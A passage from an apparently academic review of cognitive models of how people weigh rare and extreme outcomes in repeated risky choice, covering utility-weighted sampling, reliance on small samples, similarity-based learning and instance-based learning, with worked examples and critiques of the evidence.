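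*Coping with Rare and Extreme Events*, a 2026 conference abstract from Aix-Marseille University, extends the task to people, using extreme events with a probability below 2%. Much like the rats, people strongly avoided extreme losses and moderately sought jackpots, though individuals varied considerably. After an extreme loss, they avoided risky options, as if they expected another loss. After a jackpot, most moved to safer options, as if another jackpot were unlikely. The abstract links both reactions to a gambling fallacy, but only the second fits the gambler's fallacy as usually defined. The results are preliminary, since the abstract gives no sample size or percentages.

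Rarity may also affect choices when all rewards are the same size. Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior parietal cortex mediates rarity-induced decision bias*, gave mice equally large rewards. After one tone, going left earned water with probability .8 and going right with probability .2, and after another tone the probabilities were reversed. A rare reward came from the side that usually gave no water. Early in training, when the same tone returned, mice repeated a choice more often after a rare reward than after a common one. The difference grew when the experimenters cut the rare rewards to 10% and then to 5%. The effect of a common reward faded over the trials before the tone returned, while the effect of a rare one persisted or grew.

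In a similar task with 17 people, rare rewards also had more influence than common ones, but unrewarded choices did not show this effect. In the mice, the extra influence disappeared when Sheng and colleagues used light to silence a region at the back of the brain during rare trials, while the animals were hearing the tone and choosing. Silencing the region as the reward arrived made no difference.

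This finding is compatible with underweighting. Sheng and colleagues measured how much one rare reward shifts a later choice, whereas underweighting concerns the total effect of all the rare outcomes in an option's history. If common rewards are four times as frequent, they can have a larger total effect even when each has a smaller one. They did in the mouse task, since all nine mice trained with the 20% version eventually chose the better side more than 80% of the time.

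The mouse results fit poorly with the finding in *Living near the edge* that rarity adds nothing to the prominence of an outcome. The two may differ because the rare event for the mice was an unusual combination of tone, side and reward, which is closer to a surprise than to an unusual amount of money.

### Utility-weighted sampling

Paying extra attention to extreme outcomes might be a good use of limited time, even though it looks like an error. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, consider a person who judges an option by imagining a few of its possible outcomes. The obvious method is to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability and average them, but with only a few outcomes the average can be badly wrong.

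One example is Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, where surviving has a utility of 1, for the thrill, and dying has a utility of minus one billion. Someone who imagines five games has a 40% chance of imagining no deaths, and would then agree to play. To refuse at least 99.99% of the time, they would have to imagine 51 games. If an equally bad disaster had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, a person would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of thinking of it, although the risk lowers the option's expected utility by about 1,000.

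Lieder and colleagues propose utility-weighted sampling instead. The person imagines outcome $o$ with a probability $q$ that depends on how likely it is and how far its utility lies from the average:

$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|u(o) - \bar{u}|$$

Here $p(o)$ is the true probability, $u(o)$ is the utility and $\bar{u}$ is the option's expected utility. Sampling in this way makes extreme outcomes come up too often, so the person then corrects for it. Each imagined outcome gets a weight of $p/q$, which is small for outcomes that came up too often. With $s$ imagined outcomes, the estimate is

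$$\hat{u} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{s} w_j\,u(o_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{s} w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{p(o_j)}{q(o_j)}$$

The rare-loss gamble, with money counted at face value, shows how this works. Its expected value is −0.1.

| Outcome | Probability | Distance from −0.1 | Product | Chance of imagining it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1 | .9 | 1.1 | .99 | .5 | .9/.5 = 1.8 |
| Lose 10 | .1 | 9.9 | .99 | .5 | .1/.5 = 0.2 |

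Someone who imagines one gain and one loss gets

$$\frac{1.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-10)}{1.8 + 0.2} = \frac{-0.2}{2} = -0.1$$

which is exactly right after only two imagined outcomes. The plain average of the same two would be −4.5.

The two products in the table are equal because, in any gamble with two outcomes a distance $D$ apart, each product is $p(1-p)D$. The person therefore imagines the rare outcome half the time, however rare it is. A one-in-a-million disaster would come to mind as often as an ordinary day, and only the correction would stop the person from giving it too much weight.

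The method works because it makes estimates steadier. As in free sampling, a plain average of a few plays of the rare-loss gamble is either too high or far too low. When losses make up half of the imagined outcomes, most samples contain both kinds, and the correction restores the balance. For large samples, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_o \frac{p(o)^2}{q(o)}\,(u(o)-\bar{u})^2$$

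With $q = p$, which is plain averaging, this comes to $10.89/s$ for the rare-loss gamble. With the probabilities in the table, it comes to $3.92/s$, which is about a third as much and the smallest value any $q$ can give.

The formula for $q$ contains the average that the person is trying to find, so nobody could apply it directly. Lieder and colleagues suggest that memory approximates it. Each experience leaves a memory trace whose strength depends on how far the outcome was from what the person is used to. Their example is a gambler who has lost $1 on 1,345 occasions and won $1,000 once. If the gambler's average result is the reference point, the one win is as likely to come to mind as all the losses combined. Stronger memories come back more often, so the gambler does not have to decide to think about extremes. The model also predicted that the more extreme people find an event, the more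 they overestimate its frequency, and Lieder and colleagues confirmed this in new data.

### How many imagined outcomes are enough

An estimate can be wrong because it varies from sample to sample or because it is off on average (bias). Lieder and colleagues minimise only the variation, since bias shrinks faster as the number of imagined outcomes grows. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, object that this makes the model optimal only for large samples, while people often seem to imagine very few outcomes.

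In the rare-loss gamble, someone who imagines two outcomes by utility-weighted sampling has a one-in-four chance of imagining two gains, which gives an estimate of 1, and a one-in-four chance of imagining two losses, which gives −10. The mean squared error is 24.8, compared with 5.4 for a plain average of two outcomes. Corrected utility-weighted sampling is more accurate than the plain average for this gamble only when the person imagines at least eight outcomes.

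Nobandegani and colleagues propose a formula that depends on the number of imagined outcomes:

$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|u(o)-\bar{u}|\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{|u(o)-\bar{u}|\sqrt{s}}}$$

The square root is close to 1 for extreme outcomes and larger for ordinary ones, so people with little time should think of ordinary outcomes somewhat more often. As $s$ grows, the formula turns into the original one. For the rare-loss gamble with two imagined outcomes, it lowers the chance of imagining the loss only from 50% to about 45%, and the mean squared error is still about 20. The objection is sound, but the remedy is too weak, at least for this gamble, probably because both derivations rely on approximations for bias and variance that hold only for large samples.

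However, accuracy may be the wrong standard, because a person who only has to accept or refuse a gamble just needs to know whether its expected value is positive or negative. With only two imagined outcomes, a person using utility-weighted sampling would correctly refuse the rare-loss gamble 75% of the time, compared with 19% for plain averaging. If the rare loss were 5 instead of 10, the gamble would be worth taking, and people using the two methods would accept it 75% and 81% of the time, respectively. Attention to extremes therefore makes the right choice much more likely when the rare loss is large enough to make the gamble bad, and only slightly less likely when it is not.

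### Extremes that people have and have not seen

Most people accept the rare-loss gamble, although few would if they recalled outcomes in this way. One reason they accept it is that people can recall an outcome only after it has happened. If a gamble gains 1 but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000, roughly 90% of people will not have seen the loss after 100 plays, so they have no loss to recall. For the other 10%, the one loss is as likely to come to mind as all the gains together. The group as a whole will underweight the loss, although a minority gives it far more weight than its probability warrants.

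This explanation is incomplete. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, students would have seen the loss of 40 about 14 times in the session, yet they took the gamble 79% of the time. The sure loss of 4 equalled the gamble's expected value, so the simple form of utility-weighted sampling implies a rate of 50%. Recalling three outcomes at random implies 73%. For losses of a few points, then, extremes seem to get a modest boost in memory, smaller than the theory recommends. The rats' avoidance of the long wait suggests that the boost may grow with the stakes, but no experiment with people has used stakes large enough to check.

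Someone who knows a disaster only from a description can imagine it, but must then correct for how rare it is. Perfors and Van Dam's participants did this poorly, treating risks that differed fifteenfold as much the same. A household that has been flooded may therefore misjudge the risk because the flood comes to mind so easily, while one that has only seen the flood map may misjudge it because a small number on a map conveys little more than that a risk exists.

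## Models in which people rely on a few past experiences

In Barron and Erev's experiment, a person could lose 32 points about two dozen times and still take the gamble in more than half of the last 100 rounds. Such a person might remember every loss but think back to only a few rounds when making each choice. Psychologists call this hypothesis reliance on small samples. It differs from the sampling error of people who stop drawing early and so have few experiences to recall, because a person has plenty after 400 paid rounds.

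### Averaging a handful of rounds

In the simplest version, a person draws $k$ past rounds at random, averages what each option paid in those rounds, and chooses the option with the higher average. They draw again for every choice, so they can take a gamble in one round and refuse it in the next without having learned anything in between.

A sample of $k$ rounds misses an outcome of probability $p$ with probability $(1-p)^k$. Most samples therefore miss the outcome when

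$$(1-p)^k > 0.5, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad k < \frac{\log(0.5)}{\log(1-p)}$$

| Probability of the rare outcome | Most samples miss it if $k$ is below |
|---|---|
| .2 | 3.1 |
| .1 | 6.6 |
| .05 | 13.5 |
| .01 | 69.0 |
| 1 in 14,000 | about 9,700 |

Suppose a person recalls five rounds of the rare-loss gamble. With probability $.9^5 = .59$, the sample contains no loss, the gamble's average is 1, and the person takes it. Even one loss lowers the average to $(4 - 10)/5 = -1.2$, and the person refuses. They therefore gamble 59% of the time, although the gamble loses an average of 0.1 per round. Someone who averaged 1,000 rounds would refuse it about 84% of the time.

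If the gamble is reversed, so that it usually loses 1 and occasionally gains 10, the same person gambles only when the sample contains a gain, which happens 41% of the time. The model thus produces recklessness when losses are rare and caution when gains are rare, without assuming a taste for risk or distorted probabilities.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave people both of these gambles. They recruited 110 people online and assigned each to one of four choices for 100 rounds, with full feedback. The table compares their choices with those of a hypothetical person who recalls four rounds each time.

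| First option | Second option | Higher average | People chose the second | With four recalled rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for sure | the rare-loss gamble | first | 71% | 66% |
| 0 for sure | its mirror image | second | 28% | 34% |
| 6 or 0, even chances | 8 or 0, winning in the same rounds | second | 91% | 97% |
| 6 or 0, even chances | 9 or 0, winning when the first does not | second | 65% | 69% |

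People chose the second option less often in the bottom row than in the row above it, even though its average advantage was larger (4.5 against 3, compared with 4 against 3). Prospect theory cannot explain this because it values each option separately. A person who recalls whole rounds will find that the option paying 8 never does worse than the option paying 6, while the option paying 9 beats the option paying 6 in only half the rounds.

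The agreement is good, but $k = 4$ is simply the value that fits these results, and the groups were small. Predicting the choices in advance would be a harder test.

Small samples can also make people look as if they overweight a rare outcome. Suppose one option pays 2 with probability .9 and 10 with probability .1, and the other pays 12 with probability .25 and otherwise nothing. The averages are 2.8 and 3. Someone who recalls one outcome from each will choose the first option 75% of the time, because the second usually pays nothing. With three outcomes from each, the figure is 54%. An experimenter who counted money at face value would conclude that such a person gave the rare 10 a weight above .125, although the person gave it no special weight.

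This may help explain why the description-experience gap is large when one option is a sure thing and can vanish or reverse when both are risky. In *Explaining Variation in the Description-Experience Gap*, Heilprin tested the idea in two preregistered experiments with 674 people and a reanalysis of 29 earlier studies. The small-samples account explained the direction of the gap in all of them. Erev supervises this work, so a test by a laboratory with no stake in the hypothesis would be welcome.

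Reliance on small samples adds to the explanation of underweighting only when people have experienced an event several times. Real disasters can be so rare that even a lifetime of experience is a small sample. If a river floods a street in one year out of 100, most people who lived there for 68 years would recall no flood, even if they forgot nothing.

### Why a person might consult so few

Recalling and comparing experiences takes time, and the gain from each additional one shrinks quickly. Hertwig and Pleskac (2010), in *Decisions from experience*, showed the shrinking gain for free draws. They generated 1,000 random pairs of gambles and calculated how often a person would pick the better gamble by comparing sample averages. The person would be right about 60% of the time with one draw from each option, 78% with five, and 81% with seven. Going from 10 draws to 20 added two percentage points.

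Those gambles had probabilities anywhere between 0 and 1 and expected values that were usually far apart. Small samples lead to many more mistakes on the rare-loss gamble. A person who recalls one outcome will correctly refuse it 10% of the time, compared with 41% for five outcomes and 52% for seven. A habit that works well for most choices can therefore fail badly on those with a rare, large outcome. It is also hard to unlearn, because each mistake loses only a tenth of a point on average.

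Limited memory is another possible reason people rely on small samples. Hertwig and Pleskac cite an experiment in which people's working memory capacity was related to how many draws they made. But they also cite one by Robin Hau and colleagues in which people chose the same way whether or not they could see a running record of their draws. If forgetting were the main reason, the record should have changed their choices.

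People with a great deal of experience may also use only a little of it. Hertwig and Wulff describe how a doctor might do this by remembering recent patients best, relying on a few memorable cases, or thinking only of patients similar to the current one. Searching the past for similar cases takes more effort than averaging all of them, but it still produces a small sample.

### Looking for rounds like this one

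In *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev argue that people in repeated-choice experiments look at the latest sequence of outcomes, think of earlier points where the same sequence occurred, and choose the option that would have paid best next.

A person about to make their 64th choice in the rare-loss gamble might compare the last three outcomes with earlier runs of three. They have seen 60 such runs along with the outcome that followed each. Three gains in a row have a probability of .73, so if the last three outcomes were all gains, about 44 earlier runs will match. A particular order with one loss, such as loss, gain, gain, has a probability of only .081, so if the latest run contains one loss, just under five will match.

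Erev reports that the probability that the gamble looks profitable over the matching runs is .495 if the last three outcomes were gains and between .59 and .60 if one was a loss. The gamble is therefore more likely to look profitable in the three rounds after a loss than later, because the person judges it from a smaller sample.

People also do not recall the recent loss right away. It most likely followed three gains, so someone who matches the last three outcomes will recall it only after seeing three gains in a row again, from the fourth round after the loss. Someone who matches the last ten outcomes would not recall it until the eleventh round. If people differ in how far back they look, more of them will recall the loss as the rounds pass, and fewer will choose the gamble. Later, as matching runs accumulate, the one loss counts for less. This produces the dip, late peak and decline of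 wavy recency.

The account predicts the size of these effects less well. A person who always matched three outcomes would take the gamble only a little over half the time in round 64, while Horowitz and Plonsky's participants took it in 71% of all rounds. Plonsky and co-authors reproduced the stronger wave in real choices by assuming that people follow sequences most of the time but sometimes respond to trends.

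Matching is a mistake in these experiments because each round is independent of the ones before, but it is sensible wherever the past affects what happens next. Erev illustrates this with a choice between two keys, Top and Bottom. Bottom always pays 0. Top has repeated the payoffs −1, −1, −1, +2 for 15 rounds, ending with three losses. Its average so far is −0.4, but most people would press Top in round 16, because rounds 4, 8 and 12 each followed three losses and paid 2. A person who averaged five random rounds would press Top only about 26% of the time, and one who looked at the last three rounds would never press it.

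Plonsky and co-authors compared strategies that rely on a few past experiences in many kinds of changing environment. Relying on experiences that followed the same sequence of events worked better than relying on the most recent ones. For example, someone judging whether a hillside will slip after three days of rain is right to consider what happened after earlier three-day rains and ignore the many dry days in between.

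Erev points out that experiments by John Sterman and others have found that people handle change poorly. The mistakes people make in changing systems suggest that they pay too little attention to the dynamics. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people underweight rare events because they are adapted to a changing world, since that adaptation should make them good at handling change. Erev calls this an unsolved puzzle.

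### People as intuitive classifiers

*Humans as intuitive classifiers*, by Erev and Marx, extends the similarity account beyond sequences of outcomes. It compares people's choices to a decision tree, a machine-learning method that sorts past cases into branches by their features and bases each prediction on the cases in the same branch. In the example with Top and Bottom, the features are the last three payoffs, and round 16 is in the same branch as rounds 4, 8 and 12.

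People could sort their experiences by many features and use different features at different times. Each choice would then rest on a few cases that would look randomly drawn to an experimenter who did not know the features. Erev and Marx argue that this is why the model with $k$ random rounds predicts choices well when the payoffs have no pattern. In that situation, drawing rounds at random approximates the result of searching for similar cases.

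They also use the idea to explain why people give a rare event more weight after reading about it. They suggest that a written description makes past experiences with similar rare events seem relevant. They mention an experiment in which people memorised a list containing a symbol that could be read as the letter B or the number 13. Only 12% remembered it as 13, but when the experimenters asked which of the two it was, 44% said 13. In another experiment, people estimated the probability that a car had failed to start because of its fuel system at .15, and at .23 after seeing a list of possible fuel problems.

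Both results show that mentioning a possibility makes people take it more seriously, but not that a search for similar experiences is the reason. A simpler explanation based on attention would also fit. Erev and Marx offer their view as a guide to where the random-sampling model will fail, namely in environments with patterns that people can detect, and say it is not a theory with testable predictions.

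### A sampler against a running average

In a rival explanation, a person keeps only a running estimate of each option's value, not memories of individual payoffs, and updates it after every payoff at a learning rate $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is high, the estimate depends mostly on the latest payoffs, so a rare loss soon has little effect on it and the person chooses as if they underweight that loss.

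An experiment by Ofir Yakobi and colleagues has been used to compare the two explanations. In it, 246 online workers chose among three keys for 100 rounds at a time, with full feedback. One key was safe, another paid 2 points minus a tax but caused an accident, a loss of 20 points, in 3% of rounds, and the third paid 1.5 points untaxed but caused an accident in 6% of rounds. In the group whose safe key paid 0.6, raising the tax from 0.4 to 0.8 increased accidents from 2.6% to 3.8% of rounds. The increase made the taxed key less attractive, and many people switched to the most dangerous key, which now paid best in most rounds.

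Yakobi and colleagues attributed this to small samples. Spektor and Wulff (2021), in *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, showed that a running average could explain the choices about as well. They fitted the running average to the choice rates in each of the experiment's two studies and used it to predict those in the other. It predicted the first study better than the sampling models had, and the second slightly worse than the best sampling model.

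When Spektor and Wulff fitted a learning rate $\alpha$ to each person, most people fell into two groups. For 64%, $\alpha$ was at most .15, so even distant rounds affected their choices. For another 32%, whom Spektor and Wulff called myopic, $\alpha$ was at least .85, so only the last round or two affected their choices. The myopic group had more accidents on average. They turned to the safe key right after an accident, but the effect was gone one round later. Someone who recalled rounds at random would not react this way, because the latest round would be only one among many.

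Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, objected that the comparison was uneven because Spektor and Wulff's model allowed for a share of random choices, while the competing sampling models always chose the option with the higher average. They gave both models the same error rule and changed only how a person values each key, either as a running average or as the average of $k$ random rounds.

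They scored the models in two ways. For fit, they chose the parameter values that best explained a person's choices and scored the model on those same choices. For prediction, they used parameter values estimated at one tax level to predict the same person's choices at another. The table shows their scores converted to the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the key the person pressed. Guessing among three keys would score .33.

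| | Running average | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | .50 | .54 |
| Prediction | .36 | .41 |

A model can fit one set of choices well by capturing quirks that don't help predict another set. Both models were much less accurate at predicting choices than at fitting them, and the running-average model predicted little better than guessing. The random-sample model predicted better for 64% of the people.

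A possible reason is that the estimates for whole groups varied widely, although the groups differed only in what the safe key paid. With a running average, the best learning rates for the three groups were .01, .02 and .99. A rate of .01 or .02 gives the latest outcome almost no weight, and a rate of .99 gives it almost all the weight. The best values of $k$ were 20, 20 and 10. Estimates that vary this much between similar tasks are unlikely to carry over from one to the next.

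The running-average model also exaggerated how strongly people react to the latest round. People chose a key about 16 percentage points more often after a round in which it had paid best than after other rounds. The random-sample model produced a similar difference, but the running-average model produced a difference of 41 points.

Erev and colleagues conclude that running-average models explain particular results more elegantly, while sampling models predict better. In their own figures, sampling models also fit better, so the earlier disagreement seems to have come partly from the unequal error rules. The advantage is modest, though, and the two models scored almost the same for most people. Both models also underestimated how often people repeat their previous choice, predicting rates between 53% and 71% when the actual rate was about 80%.

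Neither model can produce the wave after a rare outcome. Spektor and Wulff concede this for the running average, and the random sample can't produce it because every past round has the same chance of coming to mind. The random sample also fails when there is a pattern to learn. If Top pays 4 in every fifth round and −1 otherwise, most people would surely press it in round 100. With the parameters fitted to the tax experiment, the random sample predicts that only 29% would, and the running average predicts 15%.

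### What k and similarity leave open

Experimenters can count the draws in free sampling, but with paid rounds they have to estimate $k$ by fitting the model to people's choices. For the tax experiment, Spektor and Wulff report that $k$ was 24 to 47 in the original sampling models and 10 to 20 in the later analysis of the same data. An accident with a 3% chance per round occurs at least once in most samples of 23 or more rounds. The larger values would therefore mean that people recall accidents and still sometimes choose the risky key, rather than never thinking of an accident.

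Choice rates alone may not reveal $k$ either. In the rare-loss gamble, a person who recalls three rounds gambles 73% of the time, compared with 48% for a person who recalls seven. With 12 rounds the rate rises to 66%, because a sample with 11 gains and one loss still has an average above zero.

The number of past experiences a person relies on does not seem to be fixed. In *Contradictory Deviations From Maximization*, Erev, Ert and colleagues (2023) compared several models in a preregistered study with 120 new tasks. Models that sample widely from past experience did much better than classical models, including prospect theory. But assuming that each person had a stable sample size made predictions worse, and the researchers concluded that the number of similar experiences a person uses varies from task to task. A model that needs a new $k$ for each task can describe past choices more easily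 than it can forecast new ones.

A model can also match people's choice rates without choosing the way people do. Horowitz and Plonsky gave their four choices to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small language models from 2024. Much like people, the models took the rare-loss gamble in 74% to 90% of rounds and its mirror image in less than half. But in the rare-loss gamble, the models chose the option that had paid best in the previous round 81% to 98% of the time, compared with 67% for people. People who had just lost 10 took the gamble again in the next round 67% of the time. Those who had played safe were more likely to try the gamble after seeing it lose (58%) than after seeing it win (48%). Neither recalling rounds at random nor following the last payoff explains this pattern.

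The similarity account could explain more, but similarity is loosely defined, and in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, Plonsky and Erev had to add the hot stove effect and reactions to surprise. In *Choice rates are independent from perceived patterns (when patterns are not obvious)*, Yechiam and co-authors report no significant wavy recency effect in their own data. They also argue that an experiment by Plonsky and Teodorescu changed both the pattern and how often each option did well, so it could not separate the effects of the two.

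A model based on similarity also has to specify in advance which features people compare. The last three outcomes are a natural choice in an experiment with only two buttons on the screen. A householder deciding whether to renew flood insurance might think of other wet autumns, years when the river was this high, or years when the neighbours were worried, and each comparison would bring a different handful of years to mind.

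## Models of memory and learning

A person who recalls past rounds at random, as in the small-samples model, would think of a loss from 90 rounds ago as easily as one from the last round. People more easily remember recent and frequent events. In models that include these effects, people also underweight rare losses because the memory of one has usually had time to fade before the next choice.

### Outcomes that fade from memory

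Cleotilde Gonzalez and co-authors proposed instance-based learning in 2003 for complicated tasks with changing conditions. They took its treatment of memory from ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking. In *Instance-Based Learning*, Gonzalez and Dutt (2011) simplified the theory to model a choice between two unmarked buttons.

In this model, a person stores each different outcome of each button as an instance, such as "right button, lost 10". Seeing the same outcome again strengthens the existing instance. The strength of instance $i$ in round $t$ is its activation:

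$$A_{i,t} = \ln\Big(\sum_{t_p} (t - t_p)^{-d}\Big) + \sigma \ln\Big(\frac{1-\gamma_{i,t}}{\gamma_{i,t}}\Big)$$

The sum runs over every earlier round $t_p$ in which the outcome occurred, so activation rises with each occurrence and falls as the occurrences get older. The decay $d$ sets how fast it falls. The second term adds random noise of size $\sigma$, using a new random number $\gamma_{i,t}$ between 0 and 1 for each instance in each round.

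Activation determines the probability of retrieving the instance from memory:

$$P_{i,t} = \frac{\exp(A_{i,t}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(A_{j,t}/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = \sigma\sqrt{2}$$

Here $j$ runs over all the instances stored for the same button, and $\tau$ is a temperature. At a low temperature, the most active instance takes nearly all the probability, while a high temperature spreads it more evenly. The person then combines the outcomes $x_i$ of a button into one blended value:

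$$V = \sum_i P_{i,t}\, x_i$$

With a fixed probability, called inertia, the person simply repeats the previous choice. Otherwise they choose the button with the higher blended value.

*Instance-based Learning* (Lejarraga, Dutt and Gonzalez, 2010) follows one simulated person through ten rounds of a choice between two buttons, one that always pays 3 and a gamble that pays 4 with probability .8 and otherwise 0. The person has no past payoffs to retrieve at first, so the model gives each button an imaginary payoff of 30, more than either can pay. The gamble paid 4 in round 1, which lowered its blended value (the average of its remembered payoffs, weighted by their retrieval probabilities) from 30 to 8.29, so the person tried the other button next. The gamble paid 0 in round 3 and 4 on each of the next four tries. By round 10, the 0 had a retrieval probability of .02, compared with its true probability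 of .2.

### The rare-loss gamble with a fading memory

Suppose someone has seen ten outcomes of the rare-loss gamble, nine gains of 1 and one loss of 10. Set the decay to 0.5, the usual value in ACT-R, and leave out the noise. In the full model the temperature would then drop to zero, and the person would think only of the gains, so fix it at 1 instead. The formulas now reduce to simple shares. An outcome seen $k$ draws ago contributes $k^{-0.5}$, and the contributions of all ten draws add up to 5.02. If the loss was 8 draws ago, its weight is

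$$w = \frac{8^{-0.5}}{1^{-0.5} + 2^{-0.5} + \dots + 10^{-0.5}} = \frac{0.354}{5.02} \approx .07$$

and the gamble seems to be worth $1 - 11w = +0.23$, which beats the sure 0. If the loss was the last draw, its weight is $1/5.02$, or about .20, and the gamble seems to be worth −1.19. The weight drops below 1/11, the point at which the gamble becomes attractive, when the loss is five or more draws back.

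The person has seen the loss at exactly its true rate and remembers every outcome at least partly, but they will still gamble in six of the ten positions the loss could have had. Because their memory fades, they gamble 58% of the time across all possible sequences of ten outcomes, compared with 35% for someone who gives the ten outcomes equal weight and so gambles only after seeing no loss.

Slow fading has less effect over a longer history. After 100 rounds with the same decay, even the latest outcome has a weight of only .05. The person would gamble somewhat less than half the time, about as often as someone who weighted all 100 rounds equally. Barron and Erev's participants still preferred the gamble with the rare loss after 300 rounds, so a model that relies on fading needs a faster decay to match their choices.

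### How well the model predicts choices

Gonzalez and Dutt wanted one model to explain both free sampling and paid repeated choice, which other researchers had explained with different models. For free sampling, they added only a stopping rule, which picks the number of draws at random from a distribution that matches how many draws people took.

They first fitted the model to the six problems that Hertwig and colleagues had used for free sampling and Barron and Erev for paid choices. They then fitted it to 60 problems from a 2010 contest for models that predict people's choices, and tested it on the contest's 60 new problems. The last column of the table, calculated from the fitted values, compares how easily an outcome comes to mind if it was seen once, two rounds ago, with how easily it does if it was seen once, in the last round. A value of 1 would mean that both come to mind equally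 easily.

| Choices | Decay | Noise | Inertia | Pull of the older outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six problems, free draws | 0.29 | 0.27 | .22 | .59 |
| Six problems, paid rounds | 0.86 | 0.58 | .48 | .48 |
| Contest, free draws | 8.79 | 1.17 | .63 | .03 |
| Contest, paid rounds | 5.27 | 1.46 | .09 | .17 |

Gonzalez and Dutt suggest that people forgot faster in the contest because its problems were more varied and the payoffs had decimals. But a decay ten or more times the usual value is hard to interpret as forgetting. In Szollosi and colleagues' experiments, people could say roughly how many losses they had seen in 120 rounds. They seem to remember old outcomes but make little use of them, and the decay probably measures how little they use them.

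Decay also matters less than one might infer from the table. With the values Lejarraga and colleagues fitted to the contest's paid rounds (a decay of 5 and noise of 1.5), but without random fluctuations in activation, a person would refuse the rare-loss gamble only if one of the last two outcomes was a loss, and so would take it 81% of the time. The fluctuations move that rate towards 50%.

Gonzalez and Dutt scored the models with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards accuracy and charges two points for every adjustable parameter. Lower scores are better. These are some of the scores on the 60 new problems:

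| Model | Parameters | Free draws | Paid rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-based learning | 3 | −3.4 | −750.7 |
| Contest winner, free draws | 40 | 73.2 | |
| Contest winner, paid rounds | 3 | | −750.7 |
| Averaging up to nine random draws | 1 | −6.0 | |
| Running average, adjusted for how much payoffs vary | 2 | | −792.6 |

Instance-based learning easily beat one winner and tied with the other, which was also a version of instance-based learning. A simpler model that the contest's organisers supplied as a benchmark did better in both columns.

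The scores for free draws mean very little. Gonzalez and Dutt averaged the share of risky choices over all 60 problems before comparing people with models, and people make only one choice after free draws. Each model is therefore judged on a single average, and it could be wrong about every problem and still score well if its errors cancelled out. Most of the winning model's bad score comes from the 80-point penalty for its 40 parameters.

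Lejarraga and colleagues had run a stricter test by comparing the rates of risky choice problem by problem. Their version had no inertia and only two parameters. It predicted choices in the paid rounds of the new problems better than every model in the contest, and it was more accurate than the winner on 34 of the 60 problems. On the problems used for fitting, its typical error was about 7 percentage points.

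They then applied the same version of the model, without refitting it, to two other tasks. In one, people guessed which of two lights would come on. The model's predictions correlated .97 with the choice rates in 27 variants of this task, but a rival model with four parameters had a smaller error. In the other task, 40 people made 100 choices while the odds of one option shifted by a percentage point per round for 40 rounds. Here the model had less than half the error of the contest's best sampling model. Its fading memory gives less weight to old outcomes, which helps when they are out of date, whereas the sampling model gives most past rounds equal weight and so adapts slowly.

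The parameters also transferred between free draws and paid rounds. On the contest's fitting problems, however, the values fitted to free draws described the paid rounds better than the values fitted to the paid rounds themselves (an average squared error of .0003 against .0008). This should not happen if the fitting had found the best values for the same measure of error, so the fitted decay rates are a rough guide at best.

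Instance-based learning also produces the hot stove effect without any extra assumption. In *Instance-Based Decision Making Model of Repeated Binary Choice*, Lebiere, Gonzalez and Martin gave 20 people 400 choices between a sure 11 and an even chance of 21 or 1. People saw only the payoff of the button they pressed. They chose the sure 11 about 55% of the time, as did an earlier version of the model with the usual decay of 0.5. Their preference for the sure amount peaked at just over 60% around round 50 and then faded, as expected if each new outcome matters less in a longer history.

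### Do people settle on a favourite while drawing for free?

Models of free sampling usually assume some order of draws and predict only the final choice. Instance-based learning predicts each draw, and therefore how often a person switches between buttons. Early on, the imaginary payoffs of 30 make people switch often. As these fade, one button starts to look better and the person presses it more. Gonzalez and Dutt found that switching fell similarly in both paradigms, with the two declines correlating at about .9 over the first nine draws or rounds. They concluded that people move gradually from exploring to exploiting even when draws are free, and that the two paradigms differ only in the stopping point. If so, practice in a simulator might teach people as much as choices with real consequences.

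The question matters for rare events because someone who already favours the better-looking button during free draws will press the other one less, and so is more likely to miss its rare outcome.

Hills and Hertwig, in *Two Distinct Exploratory Behaviors in Decisions From Experience*, argued that averaging over people had created the decline in switching. If one person switches on every draw and stops after four draws, and another switches on one draw in ten and takes 20, the average switching rate is 55% up to the fourth draw and 10% after that, although neither person's rate changes. In the real data, people who switched more did take fewer draws, with correlations of −.38 in Hertwig and colleagues' 2004 experiment and −.54 in the contest.

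To correct for this, Hills and Hertwig divided each person's draws into ten equal parts, and the decline in switching disappeared. They also compared the first and last quarters of each person's draws. In the 2004 experiment, 23 people switched less towards the end and 22 switched more. In the contest, 18 switched less and 20 switched more. When rounds were paid, 98 of 100 people switched less towards the end. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* confirms the decline in the contest's paid rounds and finds that people switched more when the payoffs were losses.

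This creates several problems for the model. It can predict the final choice only if one button's blended value pulls ahead during sampling, in which case each person should switch less as sampling goes on. The model also picks the number of draws without regard to switching, so it cannot explain why frequent switchers stop early. Hills and Hertwig add that the inertia values should be similar if both paradigms involved the same process, but the value was higher for paid rounds in one data set and for free draws in the other. They still call the model excellent at predicting people's final choices.

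Gonzalez and Dutt, in *Exploration and exploitation during information search and consequential choice*, answered that switching also falls when the length of the sample is held constant, and that they had found this in individual people in another data set. They then reanalysed 18,113 free draws from the contest. Between the second and the tenth draw, switching fell from 40% to 23%, and the share of draws from the button with the higher expected value rose from 52% to 60%. (They later published a corrigendum because they had misdescribed how they calculated the second figure.)

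They report the same pattern among both frequent and infrequent switchers, which answers part of the objection. But people within each group still differ in how much they switch and when they stop, so averaging could produce some of the decline. As Hills and Hertwig had pointed out, the frequent switchers also took fewer draws, a median of 8 compared with 12. The comparison of each person's first and last draws is the more direct test, and it shows no general move towards a favourite during free draws.

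### A single number for each option

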